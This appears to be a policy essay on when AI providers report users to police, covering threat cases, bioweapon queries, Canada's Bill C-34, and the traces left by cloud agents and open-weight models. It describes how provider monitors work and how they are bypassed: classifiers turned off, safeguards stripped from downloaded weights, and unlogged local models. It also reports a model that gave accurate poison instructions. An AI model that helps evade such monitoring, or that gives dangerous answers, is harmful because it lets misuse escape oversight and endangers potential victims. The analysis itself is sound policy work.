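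In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of his messages to ChatGPT, without its replies. An officer who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Deputies then checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. The deputies arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation and no prison time.

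The referral led the police to a woman who was already being stalked, and her screenshots gave them evidence independent of the chats. The referral may have saved her life, though nobody can know whether the man would have attacked her. At least one claim in his chats is doubtful, since he told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

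This success is weak evidence for the looser criteria, because the man named a victim and a deadline and would probably have met a strict test too. The referral seems to have moved slowly. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates his threat to March. If that is right, his deadline had passed before the sheriff's office received the messages in May. These accounts don't give the date of OpenAI's report, so OpenAI, the FBI or both could have caused the delay.

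Anthropic has made a similar referral. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a 30-year-old woman who allegedly told Claude twice within about 20 hours that she would attack a sheriff's office, and added that she had just gotten a gun. Anthropic's monitor flagged the messages, human reviewers judged them serious, and the company alerted the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the arrest.

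She told officers that she uses Claude like a diary. The police visit to her home seems justified, since her message was about a new gun and an imminent shooting. The criminal charge is more troubling, because people usually make a threat to someone, and she may not have expected any person to read hers. If users can face years in prison for what they type to a chatbot in a rage, a mistaken referral can do far more harm than a mistaken ban.

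Anthropic's published rule resembles OpenAI's. It lets the company disclose a user's information without legal process if it believes that an emergency could cause imminent physical harm or death and that disclosure may avert it. But each company writes its own rule, as law professor Emily Laidlaw notes in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). So the same message could lead one company to report a user to the police and another only to ban them.

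### Hundreds of questions about weapons and poisons

On July 25, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an investigation into ChatGPT users who had asked how to make biological weapons and poisons (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) summarizes the findings. OpenAI learned of hundreds of such users around the world in the summer of 2025. It told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. ChatGPT gave some users patient explanations at a high school level. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

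The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that the questions came over a longer period, from that summer onward. It also reports that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 as high-risk because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that fall. Executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and reports such queries to the police when it considers them a credible, real-world danger.

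Nobody outside OpenAI knows why these people asked, and the company may not know either. Pearl infers from the newspaper's wording that they were ordinary users, not testers hired to probe the system. They could include students, crime writers and people testing what the chatbot would refuse, as well as someone who meant to poison a relative. Neither summary links any of them to an attack. The findings show that the model gave dangerous answers and that OpenAI noticed, but they don't show that OpenAI overlooked hundreds of people who intended to poison someone.

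Even so, the decision to tell nobody is harder to defend here than it first seems. A few hundred names spread across many countries would not overwhelm the police, so that common objection to referrals does not apply. Norway's security service contacted 139 customers of Breivik's suppliers after the 2011 attacks. A similar exercise with the ChatGPT users would be feasible, though it would probably find fewer real threats, because those customers had at least bought something and the users had only asked questions.

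A test that requires an imminent risk also works poorly for these queries. If an attacker needed the model's help for weeks or months, as OpenAI expects, the attack would not be imminent for most of that time. Once it was, the attacker might no longer need the chatbot, leaving the company nothing new to review. Imminence is a sensible requirement when a user threatens to shoot someone tonight. For biological weapons, better criteria might be whether the user kept trying after refusals, deliberately got around the safeguards or mentioned access to materials.

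Banning users can't take back answers they have already received. If the model answered from memory, OpenAI may have held the only outside record of their questions. By banning the users and telling nobody, the company kept that record from anyone with the power to investigate. A government biosecurity specialist could have compared the users' names with DNA orders or chemical purchases, which OpenAI could not do.

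Other providers face the same choice. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). A person who wants a weapon can still look for help elsewhere after being blocked.

### What the law requires

The Decoder notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to report the bioweapon and poison queries. The EU requires chemical sellers to report a suspicious sale within 24 hours, but AI providers have no equivalent rule. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it isn't settled whether this applies to a private chat with a model.

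Canada has come closest to writing a rule for chatbots with the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on June 10. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate chatbots and social media. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls the bill's provisions on notifying the police a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

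| Subject | What the bill would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the police | The commission must publish guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP | Whether a company could ignore them |
| Disclosure | A chatbot company must give the commission its criteria for notifying police, "if any", and the number of notifications | Whether the notifications proved correct |
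| Looking for threats | No duty to search proactively for harmful content | How a company that didn't look would notice a threat |
| Crisis conversations | The chatbot must break off and direct a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone to a crisis service with human staff | Whether anyone else would learn of the threat |

According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's overview, the maximum fine for certain offenses is 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. But guidelines on what a company "should" do are weaker than a duty, and the words "if any" suggest that a company could lawfully have no criteria for notifying the police. Sharma welcomed the bill but objected that it lacks the reporting requirement her province had asked for (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*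 (2026)). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That wording doesn't mention imminence, so it could include a user who spends months working on a weapon. Laidlaw predicted in February that a legal standard would probably not "differ very much" from OpenAI's existing policy (620 CKRM), but the bill's wording is broader. The commission could narrow it when it writes the guidelines.

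Parliament has not passed the bill. The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). On December 5, howardalaw expected the committee to amend the bill (2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Torys expects a long wait even after the bill passes, because the government must first set up the commission and consult on its regulations.

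Canada already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. A duty to report dangerous users would be more complicated, because a company would have to predict what someone will do instead of reporting illegal material it has found.

### How certain a company should be

Laidlaw considers reporting every suspicion "just not workable", and a simple calculation supports her. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone, B the benefit of a correct referral and H the harm of a mistaken one. A referral does more good than harm on average when

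p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, after rearranging,

p > H / (B + H)

If a correct referral does 999 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the company should tell the police about anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. The threshold is this low because a mass shooting is so terrible. But that harm, H, includes both the distress to an innocent person and the time each mistaken report takes from real ones, so H rises as the number of reports grows. If H rose tenfold, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 100.

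Any threshold for reporting users to the police involves a trade-off between false reports and missed attackers, and the number of users makes this a practical problem. If a service has 500 million users, and one in 10,000 writes something in a year that gives a reviewer grounds to suspect some risk, the police would receive 50,000 reports. If 50 of those people were going to attack someone, one report in 1,000 would be correct. Suppose the law instead covered only users who state an intention to harm an identifiable person or place, and this produced 2,000 reports, including 20 of the attackers. One report in 100 would be correct, but companies would not have to report the other 30 attackers. These figures are invented, and real ones could be better or worse.

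A narrow duty to report would have covered the Florida man, but it might well have missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker, since OpenAI's reviewers found no credible and imminent plan in her messages. Her case created the demand for mandatory reports, yet reporting it may have required a broad duty, which would produce the most false accusations.

Penalties could also push companies away from the right threshold. A company that risks a large fine for failing to report an attacker, but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent person, has reason to report almost everyone. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* similarly warns that unclear duties and heavy penalties encourage companies to do more than the law requires. Another company might instead run weaker monitors, which would reduce its legal risk if the law punishes companies only for ignoring threats they know about and doesn't require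 them to search for any.

The case for mandatory reports is that companies can see what the police can't. Before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, a private company decided whether to tell the police. It had no duty to explain its decision and has since fought to keep the messages from a provincial government. British Columbia wants "clear, enforceable expectations" for reporting credible threats (B.C. government (2026)). A law would at least set the same minimum standard for every provider, which the public could then debate.

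The present evidence best supports a narrow duty to report stated threats against identifiable people or places, together with disclosure of how companies handle other cases. The technical queries need a separate route to specialists, because local police can do little with a question about a toxin. Bill C-34 would provide some of the disclosure, but it would count notifications without recording what the police found. If police told companies and the regulator which reports involved real threats, researchers could estimate the precision of referrals, and lawmakers would know whether to widen the duty.

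### Where wary users might go

People tell chatbots things they would not post on social media, and The Logic points out that Canada's attempt to regulate chatbots therefore involves much more intimate material than its earlier online harms bills did. If users expect that a private remark could be reported to the police, some will say less and others will switch to tools that nobody monitors.

Mandatory referrals could then catch fewer attackers than voluntary ones do. If voluntary referrals catch 20% of the attackers who now confide in chatbots, and mandatory referrals would catch 30% of those who kept confiding, the mandatory ones would catch more attackers only if fewer than a third stopped confiding. Nobody has measured either percentage.

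Careful planners seem the most likely to leave, while people who write in anger or despair may carry on. The woman who threatened the sheriff's office allegedly wrote her messages about six weeks after newspapers reported the first Florida case. This is weak evidence that publicity doesn't silence everyone, since she may never have read about the case. Mandatory reports would therefore probably work better against impulsive violence than against a long, secret project.

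Leaving also has a drawback for someone with a biological project, because the unmonitored model may be less capable. A person planning a shooting gives up very little. So does an unhappy user who has violent thoughts but would never act on them, except that an unmonitored model may be less likely to calm them down or direct them to a crisis service. Bill C-34 would not protect that user, since it applies only to chatbots that communicate over the internet.

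## AI agents that search for the user

When a model answers from memory, no search engine or website records the user's question. An agent that does the research runs searches and opens pages, which search engines and websites can record. But those records may show the AI provider's network address instead of the user's. Whether they identify the user depends largely on where the agent runs.

Suppose a woman asks an agent how old the house at 12 Harbor Road is and who designed it. The agent searches for the address, opens a page in the county's property records and another on a local history site, and writes her a summary. That week someone else burns the house down, and police ask Google who had searched for the address. An arsonist who had made the same request would have left the same records as she did.

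### An agent on the provider's servers

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent for paying users that works in a browser on a cloud computer and can keep working after the user shuts her laptop. It has replaced ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

ChatGPT can also search without a browser, and it typically rewrites the user's question before doing so. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025".

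"12 Harbor Road" would almost certainly stay in a rewritten query, because a search for the house would hardly work without it. The researcher's second query is more of a problem for investigators, because he never typed "CHS-114", the name of an experimental drug, and may never have heard of it. A search log used to be decent evidence that a person knew a term, but it is much weaker when a model picks the terms. If ChatGPT's memory feature is on, the rewritten query may also include facts from earlier chats, such as the user's city or diet.

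OpenAI does not give outside search companies the user's network address or account details, though it may pass on an approximate location. For business and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that Bing also receives no device or session identifiers. Google may not receive the query. In September 2026 Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, reported that ChatGPT draws on OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside suppliers, some of which copy results from Google. If one of those suppliers ran the search, Google would log the supplier's machine.

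Websites can usually tell that ChatGPT has visited. When it opens a page for a user, it may identify itself as "ChatGPT-User" and connect from addresses that OpenAI publishes. Its cloud browser also attaches a cryptographic signature to every request, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, so a site can verify where the visit came from. The programmer Simon Willison captured one of these signatures from ChatGPT agent in August 2025. It covered the site and the page and expired after an hour. The signature doesn't identify the user, so the county would know that ChatGPT had opened the page for 12 Harbor Road, and when, but not who had asked for it. Agents on Google's servers also identify themselves, as "Google-Agent", and connect from Google's own addresses.

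The provider has the fullest record. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company kept chats, the agent's browsing history and its screenshots of web pages until the user deleted them, then erased them within 90 days. Authorized staff could open them to investigate abuse or handle legal matters. For the newer cloud browser, OpenAI refers users to their general data settings and gives no separate retention period.

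The woman's own computer has much less, because the cloud browser keeps its history apart from hers. Police who seized her laptop would find her visit to ChatGPT but not the pages the agent opened. Her employer's network logs, which might have listed those sites if she had visited them herself, would contain only a connection to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave business customers a log of conversations with ChatGPT agent, but the log left out the agent's individual actions.

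### An agent inside the user's own browser

Other agents work on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser with its own cookies and history, and a Chrome extension that uses the user's existing sign-ins and open tabs. Google's Gemini Spark can also work in the user's local Chrome browser, where it can access every site the user is signed in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

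Because the browser runs on her computer, its requests should normally go out through her internet connection. If the agent types "12 Harbor Road" into Google while she is signed in, Google records a search by her account, and the county records a visit from her network address. Both records look much like those she would leave by searching herself. If the agent uses the provider's search tool instead, the query takes the same route as a cloud agent's.

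The provider also gets a copy of the browsing data, because the model that decides what to click usually runs on the provider's servers. TechSpot reports that Google's auto browse feature, which lets Gemini operate Chrome, streams its page interactions to Google, and that page content may be saved in the user's Gemini activity. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and Anthropic warns that anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation.

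The record of an agent's browsing kept on the device depends on the product. *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"*, by Venkat, describes how Chrome's history now lists the pages Gemini opened separately from those the user opened. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, left its agent's visits out of the browsing history, according to company documentation quoted by Willison.

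The difference could matter at trial. A page in a browser history has usually implied that the defendant chose to open it, but she can now say that an agent opened it in the background and that she never read it. A separate list like Chrome's would help a court test that claim, and the prompt would show what she asked the agent to do.

### An agent the user runs at home

An AI agent run at home is a program on the user's computer that connects services from several companies. It does the fetching that the provider's software does for a chatbot, and it uses a search service to run the model's queries.

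If an AI company hosts the model, the search query and the page text both pass through the company's servers, because the model wrote the query and needs the text to answer. This happens even though the company ran no search and visited no site. Both arrive with a key, a code that identifies the customer's account. The search service usually issues its own key, so it can also connect the query with a customer. The county and the history site receive a visit from the user's home connection.

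The operators of these sites may not know that a program made the visit. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft internet standard, would let any agent sign its requests as ChatGPT does. But an agent run at home would sign its requests only if its developer had built in the feature.

| Where the agent runs | Search company | Visited site | AI provider | User's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
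| Provider's servers | Rewritten query, without the user's account or address | Visit from the provider, sometimes signed | Prompt, queries and pages, under the user's account | Access to the chat, but no page visits in the browser history |
| User's browser | Query from the user's connection, with an account if signed in | Visit from the user's connection, with an account if signed in | Prompt and page content or screenshots | Page visits, in some products |
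| User's computer, with a hosted model | Query, customer's key and user's connection | Visit from the user's connection | Prompt, queries and page text, with the customer's key | Whatever the program saves |

### What a keyword warrant would return

If the woman had used an agent in her own browser to search Google, a keyword warrant would work as usual. Google would find a search for 12 Harbor Road from her account or home connection. Police would need an order to the AI provider only if they wanted to learn why she had asked.

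If a user searched through a cloud agent, Google would at best find a search from a machine belonging to OpenAI or one of its suppliers. Police might discard it as automated traffic. If John Kurtz had used one, the two searches that led Pennsylvania police to his home would instead have led them to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Police would then need a second order to learn from OpenAI which account had caused a query with that exact wording and time. This order would be about as specific as the Maine warrant. It should satisfy OpenAI's rule that a request must unambiguously identify an account, provided the company's records link outgoing queries to chats. If a supplier ran the search, police might have to get an order for the supplier first.

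The delay could make the investigation fail. Google took more than a year to respond in the Kurtz case. Under the 90-day rule for ChatGPT agent, a chat that the user deleted right after the fire would have been gone for about nine months by the time police learned which company to ask.

Police could save time by asking OpenAI at the outset for every account whose chats had led to a search for the address. This would be a reverse prompt warrant that covers the model's search queries instead of the user's prompts. A model tends to reduce a question to a few search terms, so a text search of its queries should miss fewer people than a search of prompts. It would also expose more innocent people, and the constitutional objections to reverse warrants would still apply.

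If a user runs an agent at home, a warrant served on Google might return nothing, because the agent's search service may use its own index. If the service gets its results from Google, Google would have the service's IP address, not the user's. Either way, police would need an order to the search service, which could identify the customer from the API key. An order to the AI provider could also give them the user's prompt.

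When Google supplies both the agent and the search engine, it holds the records of both. Even then, a warrant for search queries might not cover the Gemini conversation.

The second order would give some protection to the woman who was only curious about a house. If she used a cloud agent, Google's file would not contain her account or address, so police would have to go back to a judge before learning her name. Justice Jackson wanted a similar safeguard for the phone users in *Chatrie*.

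### Prompts in Google's reports to site owners

Rewriting users' prompts as search queries is supposed to keep the full prompts from search companies, but in 2025 it apparently failed. Google's Search Console shows website owners the searches that brought up their pages. TechSpot reported that in September some owners began to see whole paragraphs there, often about personal or work problems. Jason Packer, who runs an analytics firm, counted about 200 such entries, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*.

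Every entry began with the web address of an OpenAI page about ChatGPT. Google split the address into ordinary words, so the entries appeared in the reports of sites that ranked highly for those words, whatever the user had asked about. Packer and a consultant, Slobodan Manić, traced the problem to one version of ChatGPT's prompt box, which seemed to make the chatbot search almost every time and add the page's address to the start of the prompt. Packer later concluded that the software had sent the entire prompt when it should have extracted a few search terms.

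OpenAI said it had fixed an error that temporarily affected a small number of search queries. It did not confirm that the entries were prompts or that ChatGPT was taking results from Google, and Packer was not certain either. His explanation is probably right, because it fits both OpenAI's admission and Peec AI's later finding that some of ChatGPT's suppliers copy Google's results. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many prompts leaked, since Packer could count only the entries he saw.

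While the fault lasted, Google had much more than the usual search terms, so a keyword warrant could have matched words that ChatGPT would normally have removed. Strangers could read what a user had written, but neither Google nor the site owners would have received the account name, so investigators would still have needed OpenAI to identify the user.

### What the provider can see and stop

A tool call is an instruction that a model writes to make software search, open a page or fill in a form. OpenAI's biology monitor for ChatGPT agent scanned these calls as well as prompts and answers. Scanning the calls helps when the prompt doesn't reveal the subject. If a user asks an agent to check the references in a file and fill in the gaps, the subject may become clear only from the agent's searches.

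More tool calls also mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose an innocent task takes 40 calls, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

or about 39,000 false flags in a million tasks. The real number would be lower if the errors clustered in the same tasks. Still, a monitor that works well on single answers could produce far too many flags if it judged every step of an agent's work separately. It would do better to judge the task as a whole.

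The provider can also stop an agent's action before it happens. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity. It trained the agent not to look for personal information that people expect to stay private, and in tests the agent refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. Such refusals could keep an attacker from using the agent to find a victim's address.

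If an agent refuses a request, the user may search Google instead, and Google would then have the usual search record. The agent's provider would also have a record of the refused request. But the two-stage monitor checked only for biology, so OpenAI would notice a suspicious request for someone's address only if its general abuse review caught it.

### When the agent buys something

Agents can also shop. Google's *The new era of browsing* describes auto browse choosing party supplies from a photograph, adding them to a cart and applying discount codes. OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user to confirm before it makes a payment. In OpenAI's tests, the earlier ChatGPT agent asked before every financial transaction and before at least 91% of all actions that required confirmation.

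Requiring users to confirm orders mainly protects them from an agent's mistakes. It would not stop someone who wanted the goods for an attack, but it does create evidence that the account holder approved a particular order. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT agent not to buy regulated goods, but it published no separate test of this. The closest figure is the agent's 97% refusal rate for prohibited financial tasks such as gambling. Many explosives precursors have ordinary uses, so it is unclear whether an agent would treat them as regulated.

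The seller usually still knows who the customer is, because it needs a delivery address and payment. If the user signs in to a shop through the cloud browser, the shop sees her usual account. Gemini Spark may give third parties her name and contact information while working for her. When ChatGPT helps with a restaurant booking, it asks permission to share the user's name and email address with the reservation company. If an OpenTable or Yelp booking requires a credit card, ChatGPT sends the user to OpenTable to finish it.

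Sellers lose some clues about a buyer when an agent does the shopping. The cloud browser connects from OpenAI's machines, so a shop cannot run the common fraud check of comparing the buyer's network location with the delivery address. If an agent fills in the form, a chemical seller also cannot notice that a customer seems confused about a product.

Because ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests, a seller of sensitive goods, such as a chemical supplier or DNA company, could recognize its orders and require the customer to complete them personally, for example on a video call. OpenAI accepts that each website decides whether to admit its agent. This check would be less effective for agents that run in the user's own browser or on a home computer, because a seller may not be able to distinguish them from the customer.

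An AI provider may know more about a purchase than the seller does, since one conversation can contain the research, the product comparison and the order. In Breivik's case, information of this kind was spread across several institutions. The EU's duty to report suspicious chemical sales does not cover AI providers. If agents take over much of people's shopping, the company best placed to recognize a dangerous purchase may therefore not have to report it. Lawmakers could close this gap by treating a provider whose agent completes a sale as an online marketplace, which the duty does cover.

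### Whether the record is lost, moved or enriched

A cloud agent moves the identifying record to the provider and makes it more detailed, but leaves fewer copies. Suppose that after an ordinary search, the search company, a website and the user's laptop each have a 50% chance of still holding a usable record when police ask. If those chances are independent, at least one record survives

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

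of the time. With a cloud agent, police depend on the provider to identify the user, so the figure falls to 50%. An agent in the user's browser can leave all three of the old records and add the provider's, which raises the figure to about 94%. A home-run agent with a hosted model can do the same, if the program saves its own log.

A single copy of the record at the agent's provider can be more useful for early warning than three copies held in different places, because the provider can read the request, the searches and the pages together while the agent is still working. Google and the county had no reason to watch for searches about 12 Harbor Road, and neither could see the rest of the task.

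## Models that leave no log with a provider

If someone downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a private machine and has it answer only from memory, no company has a record of the question. No search engine receives a query, no monitor reads the prompt and no provider can make a referral. Police have no company to serve with a keyword warrant or a reverse prompt warrant. By contrast, when an agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider has a full record of the user's request and the pages the agent opened.

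Two recent releases show how capable downloadable models have become. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1.

### How far they trail closed models

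In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag using each open model's score on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. He found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched that score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. On a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

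*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the lag as advance notice of when a capability will be available without a provider's protections. For a few months, only companies that can monitor their users offer the newest capabilities. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with private models, so a government that tests models before release could have somewhat more time.

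The lag matters most for difficult work, such as planning a long project or fixing a failed experiment. It matters much less for established facts, which even a model far behind the frontier can know.

### What open-weight models know about hazardous biology

The AI company Reflection tested 13 open-weight models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied its own model, Beam. The models had no tools for the knowledge questions, so they answered from memory. In three of the four tests, a model had to select all the correct statements in a list and no others. In the fourth, World-Class Biology, three other models graded each model's written answers.

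| Test | Questions | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Virology | 107 | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Human pathogens | 100 | 60% | 61% (Beam) | 31% |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on human pathogens, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. One of them was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with less than a twentieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Someone seeking this kind of knowledge therefore doesn't need the largest open model.

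These scores are weak evidence of whether a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory, as Reflection acknowledges. The company did not test Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so K3.1 Pro probably contains at least as much biology knowledge as K3. The results are not evidence about Ergo, which Amazon developed separately.

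Reflection rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", even though Beam had the highest score on human pathogens. Reflection could defend that rating by pointing out that people could already download several models that know about as much. But each new developer can make the same argument about the previous release. It shows only that one more model adds little risk, and the models could still be harmful together.

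### Safeguards that a user can remove

A provider can give a hosted model protections that a downloaded model lacks. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's model with its biology classifiers turned off rarely refused requests to help get dangerous sequences past DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Every version with the full production safeguards had always refused them.

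OpenAI could make that correction because it controls the only copies of the model. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. In Reflection's tests, for example, the released version of Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure does not cover altered versions that others might make.

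Developers can also act before release. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers have tried leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training data.

### What it takes to run one

To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in a computer's memory. The space they need is roughly

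memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Thunder Compute, which sells computing power, considers running the equally large Kimi K3 on consumer hardware or a workstation infeasible. It reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialized processors for a commercial service. A single private user would need fewer, but still several data-center processors.

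Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and its smallest version is 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. A well-funded hobbyist could run a model of that size. Alpha Insights repeats a social media post from January 2026 in which a developer showed Kimi K2.5, a model about as large, running on two linked desktop computers. Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so Ergo may be harder to set up.

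By the same formula, a smaller model such as GPT-OSS-120B takes up only about 60 gigabytes, which a high-end desktop can hold. People can therefore run models that beat the expert reference on human pathogens, even though the strongest open models are too large for nearly all private machines.

Many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them. The company receives the users' prompts and can log and monitor them like any other provider. These services are cheap. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports a bill of $4.59 for giving a research task to several large models through one of them. An attacker who chose an open model for its quality or price could easily leave an ordinary prompt log with the hosting company.

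### The traces that remain

A download may leave a record with the site that hosts the files, including a network address and, if the user signed in, an account. The list of downloaders would usually be too long to help, as with a keyword warrant for a technical term. If 50,000 people downloaded a popular model, each would have on average at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the offender. The download could also have happened a year before the crime. Such a record would hardly ever identify a suspect, though it might support a case against someone already suspected.

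Running a model on rented hardware leaves a better record than running it on one's own. Someone without the hardware for a large model can rent it by the hour, and the rental company will normally have an account, a payment and the times of use. The company doesn't normally read what customers run, so it could tell police that a person rented powerful processors in March but not what that person asked the model. Companies and researchers rent the same machines for many ordinary purposes, so a rental alone is a weak sign of misuse.

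The user's device can hold the most evidence. A model's files are too large to overlook, and some programs save conversations. A forensic examiner might recover entire chats, unless the user deleted them or encrypted the disk. But police first need a suspect and grounds to seize the device, so this evidence helps at trial but gives no early warning.

A Wisconsin case from 2024 shows how such an investigation can work, although it involved an image model and no planned attack. Federal prosecutors charged a man with using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, to make sexual images of children. The model's developer had no log of his use, but investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account after he sent such images to someone there. They recovered images and evidence of his prompts from his devices.

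Published accounts of the four attack investigations from 2025 mention no downloaded language models, but this is weak evidence that attackers don't use them. A provider can search its logs after an attack and tell police about an account, as OpenAI did after the Florida State University shooting. Nobody can do this for a local model, so if police don't examine the right device, they may never learn that the attacker used one.

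Purchase records, DNA orders and tip-offs don't depend on where the model runs. A user who needs a recent or obscure fact that the model doesn't know must search for it, which leaves a query in a search company's records.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts

Hospitals, law firms and banks often want a powerful hosted model without storing their clients' secrets on another company's servers. Some providers offer them "zero data retention", meaning the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. Amazon runs its hosted version of Ergo this way, according to TrustList.

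The model still has to process readable text on the provider's servers. A monitor can therefore check the prompt and the answer and block a dangerous reply, just as it would for an ordinary user. The provider can also record that an account triggered the monitor without saving the text involved.

Without logs, the provider can't re-examine a flagged chat. In the earlier example of a million biology chats, only about one flag in 13 was correct. A reviewer would need the conversations, not just a tally of flags, to separate the dangerous chat from the 12 harmless ones. Three flags in a month from a hospital's account might come from an attacker or from its virology department. The provider also can't review old chats with an improved monitor, and a warrant would yield account details but no prompts. A 2025 court order requiring OpenAI to preserve deleted chats did not affect business customers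 with zero-data-retention contracts.

The customer may have some of the records that the provider doesn't keep. An employer can keep its own logs, knows which employee used which account and can answer a warrant. This safeguard works reasonably well in a large hospital with a compliance office. It is nearly worthless if the customer is a company with one employee, so providers have good reason to check who is asking for a no-log contract and to refuse customers they can't verify.

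Commercial pressure discourages providers from requiring logs, and Anthropic has already dropped its 30-day storage requirement for Claude Opus 5. A provider that insists on logs may lose customers to one that doesn't, or to an open-weight model on the customer's own servers, where the provider can't monitor anything.

### Chats that the operator cannot read

What an operator can monitor depends on when a chat is encrypted. Some services encrypt only the saved history. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, stores conversations with its Lumo chatbot so that only the user can unlock them. Its servers still handle readable text while the model is answering, so the company could run a monitor then. Police who later asked for the history would get text they couldn't read.

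Other systems also protect the prompt during processing:

1. The server's processor sends the user's device a signed statement identifying the software it is running.
2. The device checks that statement against a published list of approved software.
3. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt with a key that only a sealed part of the server can use.
4. The model runs inside the sealed part and returns an encrypted answer.

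In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system based on this principle, and in 2025 Meta announced one for AI features in WhatsApp. If the hardware and software work as intended, even an employee with full access to the building can't read a prompt.

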